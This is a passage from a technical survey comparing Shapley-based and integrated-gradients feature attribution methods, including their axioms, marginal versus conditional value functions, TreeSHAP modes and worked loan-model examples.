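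Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that when the baseline is zero, baseline Shapley divides a product equally among its features, while integrated gradients divides it in proportion to their exponents. They think equal division looks naive for a function like x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ at (2, 2), where integrated gradients gives feature 1 a share of 100/101. But the usual argument for equal shares still applies, because setting either feature to zero makes the product zero.

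If every exponent is 1, as in x₁·x₂·x₃, the two rules agree. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves that exactly one method satisfies a set of cost-sharing axioms for such functions, and that this uniqueness does not hold for other functions.

The exponents create a problem when features can only be 0 or 1, because two networks could give the same output for every real applicant and still get different explanations from integrated gradients. For example, x₁·x₂ and x₁²·x₂ have the same output for all four possible inputs. At (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, baseline Shapley gives each feature 1/2 for both functions. Integrated gradients also gives each feature 1/2 for x₁·x₂, but for x₁²·x₂ it gives 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂, because the functions differ at inputs like (0.5, 0.5) that can never occur.

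Baseline Shapley can also produce unrealistic inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi compare it with integrated gradients on an image with an all-black baseline. Integrated gradients uses darker versions of the image, whereas baseline Shapley mixes black pixels with original ones, which they consider less realistic.

Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients differ more on the function min(x₁, x₂). At (5, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, the output is 1. Neither feature can raise the minimum above 0 while the other is absent, so v({1}) = v({2}) = 0, and baseline Shapley gives each feature 0.5. Integrated gradients uses the straight line from (0, 0) to (5, 1). Feature 2 is the smaller one all along that line after the baseline, so the output depends only on feature 2, and integrated gradients gives feature 1 a value of 0 and feature 2 a value of 1.

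A preprint of Sundararajan and Najmi's paper gives the baseline Shapley attributions as 2.5 and −1.5, but these values don't follow from their definition. If absent features are set to zero, adding a feature never lowers the minimum here, so no attribution can be negative. We get their numbers only if we leave absent features out of the minimum, which defines a different game with v({1}) = min(5) = 5 and v({2}) = min(1) = 1. Feature 1 then gets (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, and feature 2 gets (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5.

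With the correct numbers, the choice between the methods depends on what we want to know. Both features had to move away from zero for the output to rise, which supports attributing 0.5 to each. But if we want to know which feature is holding the output down at 1, integrated gradients correctly identifies feature 2.

However, integrated gradients can change abruptly for the minimum function when the smaller feature becomes the larger one. For the input (0.99, 1) it gives 0.99 and 0, and for (1.01, 1) it gives 0 and 1. The baseline Shapley attributions barely change, from 0.495 each to 0.5 each. Many neural networks contain similar kinks, and Lundstrom and colleagues prove that integrated gradients can be hypersensitive to small changes in the input for such networks.

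### Demand monotonicity or proportionality

Both methods satisfy efficiency, linearity and dummy. They satisfy symmetry when the two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. They also satisfy affine scale invariance, which means that changing a feature's units or zero point, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change the attributions as long as we convert the model, input and baseline together.

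Two further axioms separate them:

- Demand monotonicity: if f never falls when feature i rises, then raising xᵢ, with everything else fixed, should not lower feature i's attribution.
- Proportionality: if f depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, then each attribution should be proportional to the feature's value.

Baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity but not proportionality. In the cube example, f depends only on x₁ + x₂, so proportionality would require the attributions to have the same 5 to 1 ratio as the feature values. Baseline Shapley attributes 170 to x₁ and 46 to x₂, a ratio of about 3.7 to 1.

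Integrated gradients satisfies proportionality but not demand monotonicity. For example, if a model outputs the minimum of two features, then at (0.5, 1) feature 1 is smaller and gets the whole output of 0.5. Raising feature 1 to 5 doubles the output to 1, but its attribution falls to 0. An applicant could therefore improve her income, get a better score as a result, and receive an explanation that attributes none of the score to income.

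These axioms come from economics, where they are used to share the cost of a joint project among people who demand different amounts of it. Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, studied the methods that satisfy additivity (the cost-sharing counterpart of linearity) and dummy. They considered scale invariance, demand monotonicity, a form of proportionality, and an upper bound on shares when all the goods are of the same kind. Three pairs of these axioms each single out a method or a family of methods. The last column shows the methods' results for the cube at (5, 1), with the random-order method weighting all orders equally.

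| Method | Axioms that single it out | Shares of 216 |
|---|---|---|
| Random-order values | Scale invariance, demand monotonicity | 170 and 46 |
| Aumann-Shapley pricing | Scale invariance, proportionality | 180 and 36 |
| Serial cost sharing | Demand monotonicity, upper bound | 212 and 4 |

Random-order values with equal weights correspond to baseline Shapley, and Aumann-Shapley pricing corresponds to integrated gradients. Serial cost sharing raises all demands from zero at the same speed, and each demand stops when it reaches its full amount. In the example, both features rise together to (1, 1) and share the first 8 equally, then feature 1 is assigned the remaining 208. The result depends on the units of each feature, which is a serious drawback when one feature is in dollars and another in years.

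Friedman and Moulin also prove that no other combination of their four axioms is compatible with additivity and dummy. So every method that satisfies additivity and dummy must violate either demand monotonicity or proportionality.

Proportionality is easiest to defend when the features are interchangeable quantities. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of investors who pool their money. If the return depends only on the total, it seems right to pay each investor in proportion to the amount invested. They admit that the axiom looks less sensible for machine learning. It makes little sense, for example, to add an applicant's age to her income.

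But proportionality applies to more models when combined with affine scale invariance. Many models, including logistic regression, compute a weighted sum of the features and then convert it to a probability. If we rescale each feature by its weight, the model depends only on the sum of the rescaled features, so the attributions must be proportional to βᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which are the attributions we would give for the weighted sum itself. For such models, integrated gradients preserves the features' relative shares in the sum, but baseline Shapley generally doesn't.

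### Repairing the uniqueness theorems

Sundararajan and Najmi used the cost-sharing results to prove that baseline Shapley and integrated gradients are each uniquely determined by a set of axioms. They state that, among methods that satisfy efficiency, baseline Shapley is the only one that also satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry, affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity. If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, integrated gradients is the only such method. Both results also require some technical conditions.

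To apply the economists' theorems, we must first turn the model into cost functions. A cost never falls when someone demands more, but a model's output can fall when a feature increases. Affine scale invariance lets us move the baseline to zero and make every feature value non-negative. We then write the model f as the difference of two functions that never fall as a feature increases. For example, if f never falls at a rate steeper than 3 in any feature, we can use f + 3(x₁ + … + xₙ) and subtract 3(x₁ + … + xₙ). Linearity lets us explain each function separately and subtract the attributions.

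Lundstrom and colleagues found a gap in this argument and gave a counterexample. The economists' theorems consider only methods that never charge anyone a negative share of a rising cost, and linearity and affine scale invariance don't guarantee this. In the counterexample, the model has a single feature, and the method assigns it f(x′) − f(x), the correct attribution with its sign reversed. This method satisfies both axioms but gives a negative share to a feature that raised the output.

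This disproves the reduction to cost sharing as stated, which leaves the uniqueness result for integrated gradients without a valid proof. It doesn't provide a rival to integrated gradients, since an attribution with the wrong sign violates efficiency. Baseline Shapley is in a better position because Sundararajan and Najmi, in an earlier draft, include non-negative shares as an explicit condition and note that it follows from demand monotonicity if a feature at its baseline value gets zero.

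The original 2017 paper on integrated gradients had a similar gap, but its counterexample satisfies every axiom in the claim. The paper stated that only path methods, which add up a model's changes along a route from x′ to x, satisfy efficiency, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance (the attributions depend on the function, not on how someone programmed it). Lundstrom and colleagues interpret this as covering routes on which no feature reverses direction, and averages over such routes. They then take f = x₁·x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), and follow a route from the baseline through (0, 1) and (1, 1) to the input. Feature 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 and feature 2 lowers it back to 0, so feature 1 gets an attribution of 1 and feature 2 gets −1, even though feature 2 has the same value in the input and the baseline.

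An extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity, rules out routes from the baseline to x that backtrack. If the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their values in x, no feature may get a negative attribution. For smooth functions, a method satisfies this axiom, efficiency, linearity and dummy exactly when it averages attributions over routes that don't backtrack. Integrated gradients uses one such route, the straight line, and baseline Shapley averages over the n! routes that change one feature at a time.

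Symmetry isn't unique to the straight-line path either, as *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) shows. The axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, so a method can satisfy it by following the straight line in those cases and a different path in all others. This counterexample is artificial, but *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proves that a practical method, which adapts its path to reduce noise, also preserves symmetry.

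Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then proved corrected versions. Among methods that follow a single route without backtracking, integrated gradients is the only one that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. Among baseline methods in general, it is the only one that satisfies efficiency, linearity, affine scale invariance, proportionality and non-decreasing positivity. The result Sundararajan and Najmi wanted therefore holds if we add non-decreasing positivity, and we no longer need to assume dummy or symmetry separately. But Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single attribution method is best. They suggest using axioms like proportionality to identify when integrated gradients is a good choice, and expect other properties to favour other methods in other situations.

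## Averaging over data: marginal and conditional Shapley

We can average the model's output over many possible values for the absent features instead of copying their values from one baseline. These values usually come from a set of real cases called the reference data, such as the training set. According to Chen and colleagues, two ways of using this data are by far the most common in practice.

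Marginal Shapley takes the absent features' values from a randomly chosen reference case, ignoring the values of the present features. If X′ is that random case,

v(S) = E[f(x on S, X′ elsewhere)],

where E is the average over the reference data.

Conditional Shapley averages the model's output only over cases that match the input being explained on every present feature:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X equals x on S].

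If we put the reference data in a table with one row per case, we can calculate both versions by hand. We start with the model's average output over all the rows. To add a feature in the marginal version, we overwrite its column with the input's value and keep every row, while in the conditional version we delete the rows that have a different value. The feature's marginal contribution in both versions is the change in the average output.

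The name SHAP covers both versions. Lundberg and Lee defined it with conditional averages, but these are hard to compute, so they suggested using marginal averages as an approximation. Many papers call conditional Shapley "observational" and marginal Shapley "interventional". Chen and colleagues explain that the intervention changes the model's inputs, not the real-world quantities those inputs describe.

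### The loan example

Suppose the reference data contains 100 applicants in the same proportions as the loan population. The model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ approves the 50 with a high income, so its average output is 0.5. We are explaining the prediction for an applicant who has both features.

If home ownership joins first, the marginal version marks every applicant as a home owner but leaves their incomes unchanged, so the average stays at 0.5. The conditional version keeps only the 50 home owners, and because 40 of them have a high income, the average rises to 0.8.

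| Coalition | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| Home ownership | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Attributions** | **(0.5, 0)** | **(0.35, 0.15)** |

In the conditional version, income gets ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.8) = 0.35, and home ownership gets ½ × (0.8 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.15. Home ownership gets credit, even though the model never uses it, because it is evidence of a high income.

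The credit can also be negative. Only 20% of applicants without a home have a high income, so for an applicant with a high income and no home, the conditional attributions are 0.65 for income and −0.15 for home ownership. The marginal attributions are still 0.5 and 0.

Marginal Shapley is the average of the baseline Shapley attributions over all the reference cases. In the loan example, the 50 baselines with a low income each give (1, 0) and the 50 with a high income each give (0, 0), so the average is (0.5, 0). Sundararajan and Najmi point out that averaging preserves several properties, so marginal Shapley always gives zero to an unused feature and satisfies linearity and demand monotonicity.

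### Independent features

Both versions divide the same total, which is the prediction minus the average output over the reference data. They can differ only in the output they assign when some features are present and others are absent.

If the features are independent, knowing the values of the present features doesn't help predict the absent ones. Averaging over the matching cases then gives the same result as averaging over all cases, so v(S) is the same under both definitions for every coalition S, and so are the Shapley values. For example, if half of the home owners had a high income, the 0.8 in the loan table would become 0.5, and home ownership would have a Shapley value of zero under both definitions.

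The attributions can also agree when the features are dependent. Suppose the lender approves only applicants who have both features, so f = x₁·x₂. With one feature present, v is 0.5 in the marginal version and 0.8 in the conditional version. But the two features are interchangeable in this population and model, so in both versions symmetry gives each feature half the total of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, or 0.3.

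A third version, the product of marginals, draws each absent feature separately from its own distribution. Datta and colleagues used it in their auditing framework. Marginal Shapley ignores the dependence between present and absent features, but it preserves the dependence among absent features by taking their values from the same case. The product of marginals ignores both. For f = x₁·x₂, it treats the two features as independent coin flips when both are absent, so v(∅) is 0.25 instead of 0.4. Each feature then gets 0.375, and the total rises from 0.6 to 0.75. Chen and colleagues suggest that marginal Shapley may be more common because it makes the milder assumption.

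Baseline Shapley is also a limiting case of conditional Shapley. Sundararajan and Najmi show this by constructing a distribution in which each feature independently takes its baseline value with probability 1 − ε and the input's value with probability ε, then letting ε approach zero. We can therefore see the disagreement between all these versions as one about which distribution the absent features should follow.

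### Linear models

For a linear model f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, marginal Shapley has a simple formula. Each absent feature contributes its average, βᵢμᵢ, where μᵢ is the mean of feature i in the reference data. When the feature joins, βᵢxᵢ replaces βᵢμᵢ. This change is the same for every coalition, so there is nothing left to average:

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ).

In the earlier model that adds one point for every $1,000 of income, income gets an attribution of −10 for an applicant who earns $50,000 if the mean income is $60,000. Correlations between income and other features don't change this, so a baseline at the mean of the data gives a linear model the same attributions whether or not its features are dependent.

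Conditional Shapley values do depend on the correlations between features, because we have to replace each absent feature with its expected value given the present ones. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) derives these values for linear models when the features follow a multivariate normal distribution.

With two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of ρ between them, the calculation is short. If only x₁ is present, the expected value of feature 2 is ρx₁, so v({1}) = β₁x₁ + β₂ρx₁. Averaging over the two joining orders gives

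φ₁ = β₁x₁ + ½ρ(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂).

The first term is the marginal attribution. The second moves credit between the features, and feature 2 loses exactly what feature 1 gains.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues use the example f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at (1, 1, 1), where every feature has mean 0. If the features are independent, both versions give attributions of 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have correlation ρ, marginal Shapley still gives 1, 2 and 3, but the formula above gives conditional attributions of 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. When ρ = 0.8, these are 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

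Now suppose the model doesn't use x₃, so f = x₁ + 2x₂. The conditional attributions of x₂ and x₃ become 2 − ρ and ρ. As the correlation ρ approaches 1, both attributions approach 1, so the unused x₃ gets nearly as much credit as x₂.

The same thing happens with real data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues used health survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index (BMI), but included it as a player when they explained the predictions. BMI's marginal Shapley value was zero, but its conditional Shapley value was substantial, and the other features' conditional values were smaller than when BMI wasn't a player.

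This means that conditional attributions depend on which features we include in the explanation, including features the model doesn't use. Marginal attributions don't change when we add an unused feature, because adding a dummy player doesn't change the other players' Shapley values.

### Counterexamples to the conditional version

Sundararajan and Najmi give several small examples in which conditional Shapley behaves strangely. In the first, a model returns y² and doesn't use x. The data contains three kinds of case:

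| Probability | x | y | Output y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Almost 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Very small | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The output at (5, 5) is 25 and the average output is about 2.5, so the features must divide a difference of about 22.5. Every case with x = 5 also has y = 5, so learning x alone raises the expected output to 25. Learning y alone does the same. Whichever feature is learned first therefore gets the whole difference. Conditional Shapley averages over the two orders and gives each feature 11.25, while marginal Shapley gives all 22.5 to y.

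If x were a protected characteristic, someone checking the model for discrimination could easily conclude from the attribution of 11.25 that the model uses x, even though changing x would never change the output.

Conditional attributions can also move in the wrong direction. The output of the model f = 100x + y increases with y. Suppose the data contains only the cases (x, y) = (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with probability 1/3, so the average output is about 67.3.

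For the input (1, 0), the output is 100. In this data y = 0 occurs only when x = 1, so learning that y = 0 raises the expected output from 67.3 to 100. If we already know that x = 1, learning that y = 0 lowers the expected output from 100.5 to 100. The average of these two changes is about 16.1.

For the input (1, 1), the output is 101. Learning that y = 1 lowers the expected output from 67.3 to 51, because half of the cases with y = 1 have x = 0. If we already know that x = 1, learning that y = 1 raises the expected output from 100.5 to 101. The average of these two changes is about −7.9.

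| Input | Conditional attribution of y | Marginal attribution of y |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 16.1 | −0.67 |
| (1, 1) | −7.9 | 0.33 |

Raising y from 0 to 1 increases the output by 1 but reduces y's conditional attribution by 24, which violates demand monotonicity. Someone who saw only the conditional attributions could conclude that a higher y lowers the output. Marginal and conditional Shapley also give y opposite signs for both inputs.

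The marginal attributions follow the linear formula, y minus its mean of 2/3, and rise by exactly 1, but computing them involves evaluating the model at (0, 0), a combination that never occurs in the data. These examples don't settle whether absent features should follow the correlations in the data.

The supposed failure of linearity in the third example comes from changing the players between models. Sundararajan and Najmi reuse the data from the first example and add the function x to y². At (5, 5), the combined output is 30 and the average is 3.5, so each feature gets half of the 26.5 difference, or 13.25. They compare this with the 22.5 that y gets for y² when y is the only player.

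When both features are players for both functions, y gets 11.25 for the function y². For the function x, the output is 5 and the average is 1, so y gets half the difference, or 2. These add up to 13.25, as linearity requires.

Sundararajan and Najmi also report large failures of linearity for an ensemble of two small trees. These failures could only have happened if the players or the matching cases were not the same for each tree and for the ensemble.

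Marginal Shapley can also give surprising results. In another example from the same paper, x is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3 and is independent of y, so the marginal and conditional versions agree. At x = 2, the attribution to x is about 0.03 for f = √x + y but 0 for f = x + y, even though the second model responds more strongly to x throughout the range of the data. The attribution is 0 in the second model because 2 is exactly the mean of 1, 2 and 3, while √2 is slightly above the mean of their square roots. The second model has a larger gap between its outputs at x = 2 and x = 1, which raises the attribution, but also a larger gap between those at x = 2 and x = 3, which lowers it, and the two cancel out.

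### Too few matching cases

Conditional Shapley has a practical problem when the features are continuous, because hardly any two cases have exactly the same values. If every value in the input is unique in the data, conditioning on the first feature to join leaves only one row, the input itself. That feature gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average, and the others get nothing. Averaged over all joining orders, every feature gets an equal share of that difference, regardless of how the model uses it.

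If two continuous features are independent and the model uses only one of them, the correct conditional attribution of the other is zero. Exact matching in a finite dataset gives the unused feature half the credit because a single matching row is a very poor estimate of a population average. The error comes from this estimation method, not from conditional Shapley itself.

Sundararajan and Najmi found this problem in a study of 442 diabetes patients. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of the disease after one year from ten features: age, sex, BMI, blood pressure and six blood measurements. They trained it with lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Only BMI, blood pressure and one blood measurement had non-zero coefficients, so the model didn't use the other seven features. Baseline Shapley gave these seven no credit, but conditional Shapley with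 exact matching gave them credit.

Some of this credit may reflect real correlations between the features, and that part would remain with unlimited data. The rest may come from having too few matches. The study doesn't separate the two, but the shortage of matches was certainly a serious problem, because Sundararajan and Najmi note that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data makes all ten attributions identical. The noise makes every value unique, so even a feature like sex loses its many exact matches.

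The BMI result in the mortality model is better evidence that correlations alone can give credit to an unused feature. Chen, Janizek and colleagues calculated it with the formula for normal distributions, which doesn't need exact matches but is accurate only if the data is close to normal.

One remedy is to count two values as equal if they are close enough. In the diabetes study, Sundararajan and Najmi tried thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. This made the attributions less sensitive to noise, but the two thresholds gave different results, and there was no clear way to choose between them.

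Near matches also become rare quickly as the number of features grows. If 20% of cases are close enough to the input on any one feature, and the features are independent, only about one case in ten million will be close enough on all of ten features.

### Estimating conditional distributions

Marginal Shapley doesn't have this problem, because we can take the absent features' values from any reference case, whatever the coalition. The estimate is unbiased if we choose the reference cases at random. Conditional Shapley usually requires a statistical model of how the features depend on one another, or a way to estimate the average output directly.

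In 2019, Aas, Jullum and Løland proposed several ways to model the dependence between features. The simplest assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, which gives an exact formula for the distribution of the absent features given the present ones. Another uses a Gaussian copula, which describes how features vary together separately from each feature's own distribution, so a feature like income can keep its skewed distribution. They also proposed an empirical method that gives more weight to reference cases closer to the input.

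These methods can be very inaccurate if they assume the wrong dependence between features. In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, Gnasso (2026) studies how this affects a related measure that uses conditional Shapley values to rank features over a whole population. Under certain conditions, the bias is at most proportional to the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the true copula is from the closest one the method allows. Vine copulas are more flexible because they build the dependence from pairs of features.

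Chen and colleagues describe two methods by Frye and colleagues that use neural networks instead. One trains a generative model to produce realistic values for any set of absent features. We can reuse this model to explain any predictor trained on the same kind of data, because it describes only the features. The other uses a surrogate model to estimate v(S) directly, without generating values for the absent features.

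The surrogate works because v(S) is the prediction of f(x) from the present features alone that has the smallest average squared error. We can therefore estimate v(S) by hiding some of the features and training a second model to predict the original model's output from the rest. One surrogate handles every coalition. We could instead train a separate model for each coalition, but with 14 features this requires 16,382 models, excluding the empty and full coalitions, whose values we already know.

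In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) avoid this training by using TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. TabPFN reads a table of examples and predicts outcomes for new cases without further training. To estimate v(S), they give it a table containing only the features in S and the original model's outputs.

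Olsen and Christensen first tested TabPFN on simulated data with eight normally distributed features, for which they could calculate the true Shapley values. TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods. Methods that assumed a normal distribution, or something close to one, were more accurate still, but they had an unfair advantage because the data was normal. When the data followed a different distribution, those methods were much less accurate.

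With real data, the true conditional attributions are unknown, so Olsen and Christensen measured how well each estimate of v(S) predicted f(x), averaged over coalitions and test cases. Even a perfect estimate has some error, because the features in S don't fully determine the output, but a lower error means the estimate is closer to the true v(S).

| Dataset | Features | Average correlation | Error with marginal averages | Error with TabPFN |
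|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (continuous features) | 7 | 0.89 | 8.68 | 1.14 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.129 |

The average correlation ignores signs, and the TabPFN column shows the best result among the versions that treat each coalition separately. The gap is largest for the abalone data, which has the strongest correlations. The test shows that Lundberg and Lee's suggested approximation can be very poor when features are strongly correlated. It doesn't show that marginal Shapley is a bad method, because it measures only how well marginal averages approximate conditional ones.

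TabPFN was the most accurate method on the abalone and diabetes data. On a version of the abalone data with eight features, its error was 3.3% lower than that of the previous best method, and it took about 4 minutes instead of 12 hours. However, it ran on a graphics processor and the earlier method didn't, so the times aren't directly comparable.

TabPFN did slightly worse than tree-based methods on the wine data and on a census dataset with 14 features. The models being explained there were tree ensembles, whose outputs jump from one value to another, and TabPFN does better with smooth functions. The census data still took about three days with TabPFN, compared with 35 days for the tree-based alternative.

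Two analysts who both choose conditional Shapley can still get different attributions if they estimate the conditional averages differently. Chen and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell how accurate an estimate is, because we know the true averages only in very simple cases, such as simulated, normally distributed data.

### TreeSHAP's two modes

TreeSHAP is a family of fast algorithms for explaining decision trees and tree ensembles. It has two modes, interventional and path-dependent, which use different value functions.

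The interventional mode calculates marginal Shapley exactly for the chosen reference data. It compares the input with one reference case at a time, going through the leaves of the tree. A leaf is the end of a path of conditions, such as "high income" and "under 40". For each feature on the path, the algorithm checks whether the input's value, the reference case's value, or both meet the conditions on that feature. If neither does, no mixture of the two cases can reach the leaf.

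Otherwise, suppose that a features meet the conditions only with the input's value, and b features meet them only with the reference value. A mixture reaches the leaf exactly when all a of the first group are present and all b of the second group are absent. Counting the joining orders in which a feature opens or closes the path gives its share of the leaf's output:

- (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)! for each feature that must be present.
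- −a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)! for each feature that must be absent.

Adding these shares over all the leaves gives the baseline Shapley attributions for that reference case, and averaging over the reference cases gives marginal Shapley. The algorithm doesn't need to list all 2ⁿ coalitions. Its running time is proportional to the number of reference cases, and SHAP's documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000 of them.

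The path-dependent mode needs no separate reference data, because it uses the counts of training cases stored in the tree. It follows the branch that matches the input at a split on a present feature, but at a split on an absent feature it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. Chen and colleagues classify this as a biased estimate of conditional Shapley, because the tree captures only some of the dependence between the features.

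The path-dependent attributions also depend on how the tree is built, even when the function stays the same. The simplest tree for the loan model f = x₁ has a single split on income, with half the applicants on each side. If income is absent, the average is 0.5 whether or not we know home ownership, so the attributions are (0.5, 0), the same as marginal Shapley.

A larger tree could split on home ownership first and then on income in both branches. It would make the same predictions as the smaller tree, so home ownership still wouldn't affect the prediction. But when home ownership is present and income is absent, the algorithm follows the home-owner branch, where 80% of applicants have a high income. The average prediction is then 0.8 and the attributions are (0.35, 0.15), the same as conditional Shapley. The interventional mode gives (0.5, 0) for both trees.

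Sundararajan and Najmi found the method's assumptions about the data unclear and asked Scott Lundberg about them by email. He replied that the features implicitly follow "the distribution generated by the tree". In the loan example, the two trees generate different distributions, and only the larger tree's distribution shows that home owners tend to have high incomes.

In the SHAP package, the default setting since version 0.47 has been "auto", which selects the interventional mode if the user supplies reference data and the path-dependent mode otherwise. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022), which gives a full proof of how the interventional mode works, also describes it as the default whenever there is a reference dataset. Gnasso's statement that recent releases of TreeSHAP default to the marginal version is therefore true only when the user supplies reference data.

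Other packages make different choices. shapiq, a library for Shapley values and interactions, uses the path-dependent mode unless the user asks for the interventional one. XGBoost, a library for training tree ensembles, has its own implementation, which SHAP uses to calculate path-dependent attributions for XGBoost models. Version 3.3.0 of XGBoost switched to a faster and more numerically stable algorithm (XGBoost, 2026).

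A SHAP user who passes only a tree model to the explainer therefore gets path-dependent attributions. Also passing a reference dataset gives marginal attributions, even though the user hasn't explicitly changed how absent features are treated.

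## Should absent features follow the correlations in the data?

Researchers disagree about whether marginal or conditional Shapley is right. In the loan example, the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ never uses home ownership, but marginal Shapley gives home ownership 0 and conditional Shapley gives it 0.15.

### The case for marginal Shapley

The argument for 0 has three steps:

1. An explanation of a prediction should describe the model that made it.
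2. An unused feature does nothing in the model, because changing it never changes the output.
3. Therefore an unused feature should get zero.

This argument works if describing the model means describing the function f. But the lender's model approves 80% of home owners and 20% of other applicants, and that fact depends on both the model and who applies. If an explanation may include such facts, the conclusion doesn't follow.

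Lundberg and Lee treated marginal averages as a convenient approximation to conditional ones. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal averages were correct, and that researchers are mistaken to replace them with better estimates of the conditional ones.

Their argument separates a real-world quantity from the model input that records it. An applicant's income is a fact about her life, while the income field is a number in a computer program. The two normally agree, but we can type a different number into the field to see how the output responds. Doing so doesn't change the home-ownership field, even if people with higher incomes really are more likely to buy homes, so the other fields keep their usual distribution. In the notation of causal inference, do(X_S = x_S) means setting the features in S to the values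 x_S, rather than selecting cases that already have those values. Then

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x on S, X′ elsewhere)],

which is the marginal value function.

If we instead select applicants with a high income, as conditional averages do, we also get more home owners. For a model that uses both features, the change in average output then combines the effects of the income and home-ownership fields.

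This argument relies only on the fact that a program's inputs cause its output, so it needs no assumptions about how income and home ownership influence each other in the real world. It establishes what marginal Shapley measures, but it doesn't show that an applicant or an auditor should care about the effect of editing one field, or that the model's output for the edited case is meaningful.

### Unrealistic inputs

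Supporters of conditional Shapley object that the edited cases can be unrealistic. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with handwritten digits. Marginal Shapley keeps some pixels from the image being explained and takes the rest from another image, and the mixture often looks nothing like a digit. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. If we replace pregnancy status at random, we evaluate the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

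A model learns only from realistic inputs, so its output for a pregnant man is an accident of how it was trained. Nobody will use the model on such a case, so critics argue that its behaviour there shouldn't influence an explanation.

Frye and colleagues point out that two models can behave identically on all realistic inputs and still get different marginal explanations. Suppose every loan applicant with a high income owns a home and nobody else does. A model that returns x₁ and a model that returns x₂ make the same decision about every applicant. For an applicant with both features, marginal Shapley gives (0.5, 0) for the model x₁ and (0, 0.5) for the model x₂. Conditional Shapley gives (0.25, 0.25) for both.

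Whether the two models should get the same explanation depends on whether the population stays the same. If the lender expands to a city where many people with high incomes rent, the models will refuse different people. Unlike the conditional attributions, the marginal ones would have revealed this difference in advance.

To measure how misleading unrealistic inputs can be, Hooker and Mentch studied permutation importance, which is how much a model's error grows when one feature's values are shuffled across the dataset. The shuffling mixes values from different cases in a similar way to Shapley calculations, although permutation importance isn't a Shapley value. They generated data from a linear formula with ten features, five of which had a coefficient of 1, and trained random forests and neural networks on 2,000 cases at a time.

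When all features were independent, the five correctly ranked equally. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, both types of model made that pair look more important than the other three, and often more important than a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear models kept the correct ranking.

A simpler simulation shows why this happens. The outcome is x₁ plus noise, while x₂ is irrelevant but strongly correlated with x₁. The training data contains almost no cases with a high x₁ and a low x₂. For such a case, some trees base their output on training cases where both values are high, and others on cases where both are low. The forest's output therefore varies with x₂ in this region, and shuffling x₂ increases the error. The problem with neural networks is different: their outputs far from the data vary a lot from one trained network to another.

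Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest on hourly bicycle rental data. Temperature ranked as important when they shuffled its values without retraining the forest, but as quite unimportant when they retrained after shuffling. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, also conclude that unrestricted shuffling is flawed, and propose three alternatives that reduce or eliminate the problem.

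A supporter of marginal Shapley can correctly reply that the forest does respond to x₂ at these inputs, so crediting x₂ accurately describes the forest as a function. But that credit would mislead someone who wants to know what drives the forest's predictions for real cases.

Frye and colleagues tested Shapley values on a task with a known answer. They generated datasets of 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features each. In 99% of the cases, all 20 values are close to 0 or all 20 are close to 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five values are close to either 0 or 1 and the remaining fifteen are close to the other. They trained outlier detectors that classified every case correctly, then used Shapley values to explain why the detectors flagged the outliers. They counted an explanation as correct only if the first five features received the five largest attributions.

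With marginal Shapley, about a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the data had very little noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional Shapley, calculated from the true distributions, had a far lower error rate. Marginal Shapley failed because it created new outliers. When it combined values near 0 from one case with values near 1 from another, the detector often flagged the combination, regardless of which features had made the original case an outlier.

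An outlier detector is an extreme test because it is designed to react to unusual combinations. The result is still strong evidence that unrealistic inputs can spoil an explanation, because the correct answer comes from how the outliers were made, not from either value function.

### Experiments that assume the answer

Other experiments take one version as the correct answer and measure how far the other is from it.

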